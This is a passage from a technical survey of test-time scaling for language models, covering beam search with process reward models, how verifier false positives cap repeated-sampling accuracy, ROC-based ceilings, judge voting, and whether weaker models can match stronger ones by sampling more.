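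*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that none of the tree-search methods it tested outperformed best-of-n, although they required more computation. Methods that relied on accurate scores at every step did significantly worse than the best method, while beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not. The process reward model poorly estimated the chance that a partial solution would succeed, and its estimates became less reliable as solutions grew longer. Among the tree methods, the one with the best average rank was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used scores only from finished answers.

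### When the beam is too narrow

Beam search can also fail when the evaluator makes no errors. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which the evaluator returns the exact average reward the model would earn by continuing from a partial answer. Developers often train process reward models to estimate this average because they can measure it by having the model complete the partial answer many times.

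In a version with 20 steps, the model writes a 0 or a 1 at each step with equal probability. An answer that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. The model writes those ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so the average reward after an initial 0 is 1/1,024, half the average after an initial 1.

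For the first ten steps, every partial answer that starts with 1 therefore outranks every one that starts with 0. By the tenth step, 512 partial answers start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. The search discards the path to a reward of 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512. A procedure that draws answers with probability proportional to their reward would get an average reward of at least 1/3.

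A wider beam helps here, but its width must exceed 1,024 to guarantee that it keeps a path to the reward of 1. At step 11, such a path only ties with the 1,024 candidates that start with 1, so a beam width of 1,024 or less could lose it. The necessary width also doubles with every two additional steps, which makes it impractical for long answers. If the evaluator scored candidates by the best reward still reachable instead of the average, a beam width of 1 would be enough.

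*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search that ranks partial answers by the model's own estimated probabilities and uses a reward model only for the final choice. Widening the beam lowers the risk of pruning the right answer if the search ignores rarely sampled tokens and the right partial answer is always more probable than its competitors. Perplexity scoring depends on much the same condition as the second of these, and the results of Dalal and colleagues suggest that this condition often fails for real questions. He and colleagues construct a case where it does not hold, and a search of width 1 loses the right answer at least three times in four, however many tokens the search samples.

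Even when the condition holds, a wide beam only ensures that the right answer is among the final candidates. The reward model still has to score it highest, and He and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss contains an error term that does not shrink with a wider beam or more samples.

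## How do a verifier's false positives cap the gains from repeated sampling?

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what repeated sampling can achieve, even if the model eventually finds a right answer to every question. In the accept-or-reject example in the first section, accuracy levelled off at 69%, the share of accepted answers that were right. The ceiling is lowest on hard questions, where extra attempts would otherwise help most.

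### Coverage keeps rising after selection stalls

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, a gain of about 20 problems. They also tried choosing a single answer by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by that score. The largest improvement among these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one problem. Iyengar, working from the same samples, puts the accuracy of majority voting near 43%.

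Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stops improving accuracy as samples are added. With enough samples, a vote returns the model's most common answer, so accuracy settles at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a problem are right and 40% agree on the same wrong answer. A vote among thousands of samples will almost always pick that wrong answer, even though a single sample is right 30% of the time. According to Bay and Yearick, the vote settles within a few dozen samples.

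Picking the highest-scoring answer also brings most of its benefit early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 collections of scored answers. In the median collection, accuracy came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth sample. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a large gap between coverage and selection on unfamiliar geometry problems. With 16 samples, coverage was 69%, but the selected answer was right only 38% of the time. That 31-point gap was up from 22 points with eight samples.

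A selector may perform poorly because nobody could recognize the right answers, for instance if the model guessed them. Brown and colleagues checked this by reading 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the right number. More than 90% used valid reasoning, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier could have used that reasoning to identify them. In the geometry audit, however, a critic model refuted most of the right-answer solutions, and human checkers agreed with it in all 20 cases they reviewed.

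Coverage itself contains false positives if bad reasoning can produce a right final answer. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem whose answer key was wrong, and the problem counted as solved because some of the 8-billion-parameter model's samples matched the wrong answer.

A similar difficulty arises in programming. With 250 attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct raised its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% to 56%. The same unit tests accepted the fixes and defined success, so the 56% includes any bad fixes that passed. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results when Brown and colleagues ran them repeatedly on the same code. Some fixes passed on some runs and failed on others, so making 250 attempts gives many chances for a fix to pass by luck.

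### Deriving the ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for accept-or-reject selection. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the acceptance rate on wrong answers. A single attempt then produces

- an accepted right answer with probability a = τp;
- an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

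The system succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 answers and the next one is both accepted and right, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities over N attempts gives a geometric series, whose sum is

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves a/s as the ceiling. This is the verifier's precision on that question, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct.

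Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, 14% of its samples are accepted and 9.5% are both accepted and right, so the ceiling on accuracy is 9.5/14, or 68%. If the model solves the question 1% of the time, the ceiling is 16%.

| Attempts | Coverage, 10% solve rate | Success, 10% solve rate | Coverage, 1% solve rate | Success, 1% solve rate |
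|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 | 96% | 67% | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 68% | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% | over 99.9% | 16% |

The odds that an accepted answer is right are the model's own odds of answering correctly multiplied by τ/f, which is 19 here. At a 10% solve rate, odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9. At a 1% solve rate, odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. To reach a 95% ceiling at a 1% solve rate, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

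The success rate never falls as N grows, because an extra attempt affects the result only when the verifier has rejected every earlier one. But users also receive more wrong answers. At a 1% solve rate, the system returns a wrong answer 5% of the time with one attempt and 84% of the time with 100.

False positives matter little while N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. If f is one in a thousand, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

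The formula applies to one question at a time, and a benchmark's ceiling is the average over its questions. When Iyengar ran programs from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the example tests that come with each problem, the tests for most problems accepted no wrong programs, but the tests for a few accepted many. With such a mixture, the benchmark average can keep rising slowly long after some questions have levelled off. The formula also assumes that attempts at a question are independent, which fails if a model keeps producing near-copies of the same answer.

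### A late acceptance is a bad sign

The number of attempts doesn't affect precision on a single question, but across many questions, precision is lower for answers accepted on later attempts, because a question that takes ten attempts is probably a hard one. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 1% chance on the other half. With the verifier from the example above, 13% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 82% of those accepted on the tenth.

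In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many samples it took to get both accepted and rejected answers, then had human experts recheck the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of accepted answers wrong on problems that took two samples, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight.

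Two language models that rechecked the answers also found more errors on the harder problems, but they missed many that people caught. One found errors at about half the human rate and the other at about a quarter. A team that uses another model to estimate a verifier's false positives may therefore greatly overestimate the ceiling.

### Why the highest score can do worse than any passing score

Best-of-n tends instead to the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. Iyengar writes the probability that an answer with score y is right as

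η(y) = p·g_c(y) / (p·g_c(y) + (1 − p)·g_w(y))

where g_c and g_w are the densities of the scores of right and wrong answers. The limit for best-of-n is the value that η approaches near the top of the range, if there is one. Accept-or-reject selection depends on average precision over all accepted answers, so the two methods can end up far apart even when they use the same scores.

In an invented example, a scorer gives each answer a low, medium or high score. Of every 100 answers, 50 score low (10 right, 40 wrong), 45 score medium (39 right, 6 wrong) and 5 score high (1 right, 4 wrong). One method returns the highest-scoring answer, breaking ties at random. The other accepts any answer with a medium or high score.

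| Samples | Highest score | Any medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 30 | 34% | 80% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% |

With 100 samples, at least one answer nearly always has a high score, but only one in five high-scoring answers is right. The accepting method ranks high and medium scores equally, so the five misleading answers barely affect it. It does worse with a single sample because it returns nothing half the time.

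Picking the highest-scoring answer works better with some other score distributions. If four of the five high-scoring answers were right instead of one, this method would no longer lead to a collapse. Which method is better has to be measured for each scorer and set of questions, as the contrast between MATH-500 and GPQA in Iyengar's data showed earlier.

### Reading the ceiling from an ROC curve

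Most verifiers that accept or reject answers do so by comparing a score with a threshold, which engineers can adjust. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers that pass, T (vertical axis), against the share of wrong answers that pass, F (horizontal axis), as the threshold changes. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that nothing passes, to the top right, where everything passes.

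*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model's solve rate and this curve completely determine accuracy on a question, for both best-of-n and accept-or-reject selection. In the paper's setup, accept-or-reject selection continues until an answer passes, so its accuracy equals its precision. For any threshold, precision depends on T/F, the slope of a straight line from the origin to that threshold's point on the curve.

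As the threshold becomes stricter, the point slides towards the origin, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve itself at the origin. Calling that slope m, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy tends to

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Best-of-n has the same limit. In the example with three scores, a threshold that passes only high scores accepts 2% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, so the slope is 0.25. With p = 0.5, the limit is 20%, as in the last row of the table. The accepting method stayed at 80% only because its threshold didn't change as the number of samples grew. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and both methods reach 100%.

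The curve's shape also determines whether best-of-n can overoptimize. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it only gets flatter from left to right, best-of-n accuracy never falls as n grows. The curve in the example isn't concave, because it rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The curve for normally distributed scores isn't concave either when the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers.

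With a concave curve, accept-or-reject selection is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. It stops early on questions where a good answer comes quickly, while best-of-n always draws all n samples. However, its running time is unpredictable, and its attempts are harder to generate in parallel.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with open Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. A model reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10, and the main experiments averaged five such scores. For a few questions, they drew 1,000 answers and estimated the ROC curve, which closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. They used the same answers to estimate the curve and to simulate selection, so the close match confirms the algebra but is weaker evidence that the curve can forecast results on fresh answers. Across both full benchmarks, the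 accepting method did better at small budgets, and the gap disappeared at larger ones.

Accuracy at small sampling budgets is a poor guide to the ceiling. It depends mainly on the upper right of the verifier's ROC curve, while accuracy at large budgets depends mainly on the lower left, and the shape of one end hardly restricts the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n accuracy curve that levels off below 100%, two other scorers could match it as closely as desired up to any chosen n, yet as n grows further, one scorer's accuracy would tend to 0% and the other's to 100%. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. On the whole benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones.

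### How far selection may move from the model

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, ask how much a verifier's errors cost when selection may change the model's behaviour only by a limited amount. They express the limit as a number β. For each selected answer, take the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability under the model. The average of this ratio over selected answers must not exceed β, so β = 1 allows no selection at all. (They call this limit "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@n.)

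With a perfect verifier, the highest success rate within the limit is

p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1))

until it reaches 100% at β = 1/p. Mukherjee and colleagues then calculate how far an imperfect verifier falls short of this ideal. The shortfall passes through three stages as β grows:

1. At small β, it grows roughly in proportion to √β, because the ideal improves faster than the real system.
2. In an intermediate range, it can shrink if the verifier accepts fewer answers than are actually right.
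3. At large β, it stays constant.

The earlier example had a 10% solve rate and a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. With a limit of β = 4, the ideal success rate is 62%, and the imperfect verifier achieves about 50%. From β = 10 onwards, the ideal is 100% and the verifier achieves 68%. The shortfall grows from 12 points to 32, although the actual success rate also rises. In experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the measured shortfall followed the predicted stages.

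The formula for the final stage uses Youden's index, J = τ − f, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy. The shortfall is

(1 − p) × (1 − (p/s) × J)

Substituting the definitions of s and J reduces this to 1 − a/s, so Iyengar's formula and this one give the same ceiling. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that J dictates the level of the plateau, but J alone is a poor guide. At a 10% solve rate, each of these verifiers has a J of 0.9:

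| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |

The search ends when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, whereas rejecting a right one just requires another attempt. With a large budget, it is therefore worth rejecting some right answers to eliminate false positives.

### Does asking more judges raise the ceiling?

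Repeating a check removes only a verifier's random mistakes. Iyengar measured how much repetition helps, using the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the system accepted an answer when most of the verdicts were positive.

On GPQA, calling the judge nine times per answer instead of once raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. With 64 answers, this takes 576 judge calls per question instead of 64. On MATH-500, calling the judge nine times instead of once changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

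The judges on MATH-500 made too many of the same mistakes for a majority vote to help. About a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept such an answer, because most of the judges already accept it.

More calls also help right answers that most judges accept, so a rise in false positives isn't necessarily harmful. Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k calls accepts a right and a wrong answer. Extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when

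F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

which means that voting multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of right ones. The condition follows from the ceiling formula, where only the ratio of the two rates matters.

Iyengar illustrates both outcomes for a question with a 40% solve rate. Suppose a judge accepts each of 60% of the wrong answers with probability 75%, and each of the other 40% with probability 5%. One judge then accepts a wrong answer 47% of the time, and a very large panel does so 60% of the time. If judges always accept 90% of the right answers and always reject the other 10%, the panel accepts the same share of right answers as one judge, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If a judge instead accepts each right answer with probability 60%, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

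In the real data for MATH-500, nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of right answers by 1.03, averaged over all answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the questions, but its average hardly changed, at about 72%. On GPQA, the extra calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of right answers by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 57% to 64%.

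A stricter rule is to return an answer only if every check accepts it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) finds that errors shared by the checks limit this rule too.

Even a small blind spot (a set of wrong answers that the verifier always accepts) limits how much repeated checks can help. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the verifier's errors are independent from one check to the next, requiring two acceptances raises the ceiling on accuracy from 69% to 98%. But if 1% of the wrong answers always pass, and occasional errors on the others make up the rest of the 5%, two checks raise the ceiling only to 91%, and a thousand checks to 92%. Raising it further requires a verifier with different blind spots.

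### When a strict verifier costs more than it gains

A stricter threshold usually raises the ceiling, but it also rejects more correct answers, which hurts when there are few attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software agent on its own resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt. Iyengar then accepted only fixes that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct. The success rate dropped to 25.1%, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

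Part of this loss comes from counting an empty response as a failure. If a wrong fix does no more damage than no fix, a system with one attempt should submit that attempt even if the verifier rejects it. Mukherjee and colleagues study a similar fallback for repeated sampling, which returns a spare answer when the verifier rejects all the others.

With more attempts, the balance changes. Compare the verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones with a stricter one that accepts 50% and 0.5%, at a 10% solve rate:

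| Attempts | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 30 | 67% | 75% |
| 100 | 68% | 91% |

The strict verifier overtakes the lenient one at 23 attempts. In Iyengar's experiment with the software agent, the change came sooner. The planning method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

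## Can a weaker model match a stronger one by sampling more?

Many attempts from a weaker model can sometimes match one attempt from a stronger model. With accept-or-reject selection, the weaker model's accuracy on each question levels off at a ceiling, which is the share of its accepted answers that are right. If the average ceiling is below the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy, more sampling cannot close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases on two programming benchmarks. In a later experiment on the same benchmarks, eight attempts from the weaker model were enough for some pairs of models.

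### A ceiling below the stronger model's first attempt

The two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each. Stroebl and colleagues used these tests as the verifier, and assumed that a program was correct if it passed every test in the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval task because it so often produced nothing that passed.

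They also removed tasks where some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, along with 28 MBPP tasks whose extended tests appeared faulty. On the remaining 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks, the verifier accepted every right answer, so its only errors were false positives.

A weaker model cannot catch up if

P(strong model is right) > P(weak model is right, given that the verifier accepts)

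The left side is the stronger model's accuracy with one attempt and no verifier. The right side is the accuracy the weaker model approaches as its sampling budget grows without limit.

The right side has to be an average over tasks, because pooling all the accepted answers can greatly overstate the ceiling. Suppose a model solves one task 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are right 95% of the time on the easy task and 17% of the time on the hard one, so the ceiling is their average, 56%. If we instead pool equal numbers of samples from each task, 87% of accepted answers are right, because most of them come from the easy task.

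On both benchmarks, models with lower single-attempt accuracy also had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model compared. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

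The programs that wrongly passed the tests often had simple bugs. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program by CodeGen-6B also converted them to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Another program, by Code Llama 7B, sorted a list of number words but dropped the duplicates. False positives were also less readable than correct programs. When Stroebl and colleagues asked for a particular naming style, line length or level of commenting, the false positives met these requirements less often.

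The paper was last revised in March 2026, but it uses old models, including CodeGen, Vicuna 7B, Code Llama and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The inequality applies to any pair of models, but these measurements don't show which current models satisfy it.

### When eight attempts are enough

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) asked whether a small model that fits on a local computer can replace a large one. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and two harder programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The small models wrote eight programs per task. A selector ran the visible tests and returned the passing program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. If none passed, it applied the same rule to all eight. Hidden tests then determined whether the returned program was correct.

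| Model and attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, eight attempts | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7B, eight attempts | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 14B, eight attempts | 79.4% | 89.5% | 33.9% | 66.3% |
| 32B, one attempt | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

With eight attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly tied with the 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beat it on the other two benchmarks. It also needed less than a quarter of the memory. On an Nvidia B200 processor it was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster, because generating eight programs in parallel takes much less than eight times as long as generating one.

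The inequality doesn't hold for this pair, so these results don't contradict it. Models from the same family and generation are much closer in ability than Vicuna 7B and GPT-4o. Galanti and colleagues also found that coverage changed much less with model size than single-attempt accuracy did, so the smaller models could usually write a correct program, but less reliably.

The 3-billion-parameter model fell short on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and the results for eight attempts don't show whether more attempts would have closed the gap. Only the smaller models had access to the visible tests. That comparison is reasonable for someone who can't run the large model, but the large model would probably improve too with eight attempts and the same tests.

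### What a wrong answer costs

A wrong answer and no answer lower accuracy equally, but in software, a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that penalized false positives. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and went through them in random order, stopping at the first one that passed the original tests or after K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, finding nothing scored 0, and a false positive lost a fixed number of points, set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings.

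When each false positive carried a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though computation carried no penalty. If the penalty for false positives is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

These limits arise because one more attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that a newly accepted answer is right exceed the penalty for a wrong one, relative to the reward for a right one. If a wrong answer loses 4 points and a right one earns 1, more than 80% of the answers accepted on that attempt must be right. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the model must solve the task on more than one in six attempts. On harder tasks, even the first attempt loses points on average.

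Each sample is independent of the earlier ones, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong still rises with the number of attempts. As described in the previous section, the easy tasks are settled early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. With the same verifier, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong on a task the model solves half the time, and 83% are wrong on a task it solves 1% of the time. The effect is strong on HumanEval, where Stroebl and colleagues found that models tend to solve a task either almost every time or almost never.

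Their paper also models this process by dividing tasks into two groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The original tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. The table shows what these values imply.

| Attempt limit | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Error share on the last attempt | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 4 |
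|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 42% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 62% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| None | 72% | 28% | 63% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

The second attempt raises accuracy by 8 points and the share of wrong programs by 6 points. That is a small net gain if the penalty for a wrong program is 1, and a clear loss if it is 4. If the penalty is more than about 5, the model shouldn't attempt the tasks at all. With a penalty of 10, the best number of attempts is zero for almost every model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted in this way.

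The decline is steeper for some models than for others. The error share rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best number of attempts was much higher for those models, especially when the penalty for an error was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also don't estimate the penalty for a wrong program in any real application, so they show how the best number of attempts depends on that penalty but don't recommend a particular number.

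### Late answers checked by people

The same rise appears outside programming, in the human-checked mathematics answers described in the previous section. Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and compared each final answer with an answer key. Three mathematics PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of the three problem groups in the table below, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each group.

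| Attempts needed | Wrong according to people | Wrong according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the human figures have a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance. Only one person checked each solution, so the experiment didn't measure how often the experts would have disagreed.

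Since the solutions had already matched an answer key, most of these errors are probably right answers with bad reasoning. The language-model checkers had instructions to fail lucky guesses and unsupported answers. In one case study, a Llama solution became a string of unrelated words before giving 2.414, an approximation of the reference answer √2 + 1. For a user who needs only the number, the error share would be much lower than the table shows. Rao and colleagues needed sound reasoning as well, because they were choosing solutions to train a model on.

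They also give a formula that correctly predicts a rise but greatly overstates its size. It assumes that the verifier accepts the same fraction of wrong answers on every problem, and it estimates the pass rate as 1/N if the first acceptance comes on attempt N. With an error share of 28% at a pass rate of one half, the formula gives 84% at a pass rate of one quarter, far above anything the experts found. One success in four attempts is weak evidence that the true pass rate is only 25%, and wrong answers to harder problems may also match the key less often.

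### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Iyengar found that the "false-positive rate" on HumanEval rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which seems to contradict the main finding of Stroebl and colleagues. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and this rate is 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Iyengar also found a correlation of 0.95 across ten models on MBPP and the same ordering on CodeContests.

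Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Iyengar measures how often wrong answers are accepted, which is higher for stronger models, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Their abstract reports a strong correlation between accuracy and the false-positive rate without giving its direction, which adds to the confusion.

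Both findings hold for the same data, because Iyengar reused the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. The example below combines the two extreme acceptance rates with invented solve rates of 10% and 90%.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 (1.5% of wrong answers) | 31 (31% of wrong answers) |
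| Error share among accepted answers | 12% | 3% |

A wrong answer from the strong model is about 21 times as likely to pass as one from the weak model, but the strong model's odds of being right are 81 times as high. Because the second factor is larger, a smaller share of the strong model's passing answers are wrong.

When both models are equally likely to solve a question, however, the strong model has the lower ceiling. If each solves a question 10% of the time and the acceptance rates stay the same, 88% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, compared with only 26% of the strong model's. A stronger model has a higher ceiling on a benchmark because it solves more of the questions reliably, even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

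The 31% figure might partly reflect which tasks GPT-4o gets wrong, if those tasks tend to have poor tests. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing models only on questions that every model got wrong at least once. It used 15 models both to answer questions and to judge the answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges followed this pattern.

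Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' solutions more often contain obvious errors, such as self-contradictions, that a judge can catch. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks sound.

If the verifier gives a score, adjusting the threshold for each answering model can remove the difference in how often their wrong answers pass. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its 8-billion-parameter version gave to MATH-500 problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

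The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, whether they were right or wrong. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests. With both reward models and unit tests, error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, so a team that changes the answering model should measure them again.

### How far can a better verifier close the gap?

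The limit that Stroebl and colleagues found depends on both the model and the verifier, so a better verifier can raise it. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 64 answers per question from each model and measured the accuracy of the answers it accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering the answers this way and by 2.5 points after. Across pairs of weak and strong models on the full sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, verification mostly narrowed the gap by 30% to 50%.

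Both models in each pair used the verifier, which makes this a harder test for the weaker model than a comparison with one unchecked answer from the stronger model. In a separate case study, a weak model with a strong verifier matched a strong model used alone, with fewer tokens in total.

Combining several weak verifiers can also help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, the combined score that Iyengar later tested on MATH-500 and GPQA. With models of about 8 billion parameters, Weaver came within 1.6% of the accuracy of majority voting with 70-billion-parameter models. With 70-billion-parameter models, it beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 1.0%.

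New programming tasks rarely come with tests, so a model often has to write the tests as well as the program. Stroebl and colleagues suggested that this could widen the gap between weak and strong models, since their verifiers would then differ too and might reject correct programs. Galanti and colleagues found that model-written tests still recovered much of the accuracy lost by using a smaller model. On BigCodeBench, the main obstacle was that these tests often failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, even many attempts produced no correct program for some problems.

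The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker. A weaker model can then match a stronger one on any theorem it has some chance of proving, but it may need many attempts. A model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts would need about 23,000 attempts to match a model that succeeds 90% of the time on its first attempt.

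## Can the best number of samples be found in advance?

A team can find the number of samples at which true quality peaks before deployment if it can measure true quality on a set of similar prompts. Without those measurements, it has to assume something about how proxy scores relate to quality, because the scores alone don't show which answers are good. The best number on average can still be too high or too low for many individual prompts.

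### A curve with at most one turn

Finding the best n is much easier if the curve turns only once. Khalaf and colleagues published a theorem to this effect: under certain conditions, expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one extremum (a highest or lowest point). That leaves four possible shapes:

- a steady rise (monotonic improvement);
- a rise and then a fall (reward hacking);
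- a fall and then a rise (reward grokking);
- a steady fall (immediate decline).

The theorem describes each answer by its percentile u in the proxy ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Best-of-n returns percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its expected true reward is

R(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The main condition is that a larger budget must consistently favour higher percentiles. For budgets m > n, the ratio of the two densities is (m/n)·u^(m−n), which always rises with u, so best-of-n meets this condition. True reward must also be bounded.

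The two ends of r(u) determine the shape of R(n). If true reward rises with u at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, R(n) rises and then falls. If it rises at both ends, so does R(n). When true reward is highest at a low percentile, the calculated peak can lie below n = 1, in which case R(n) only falls as the user draws more samples.

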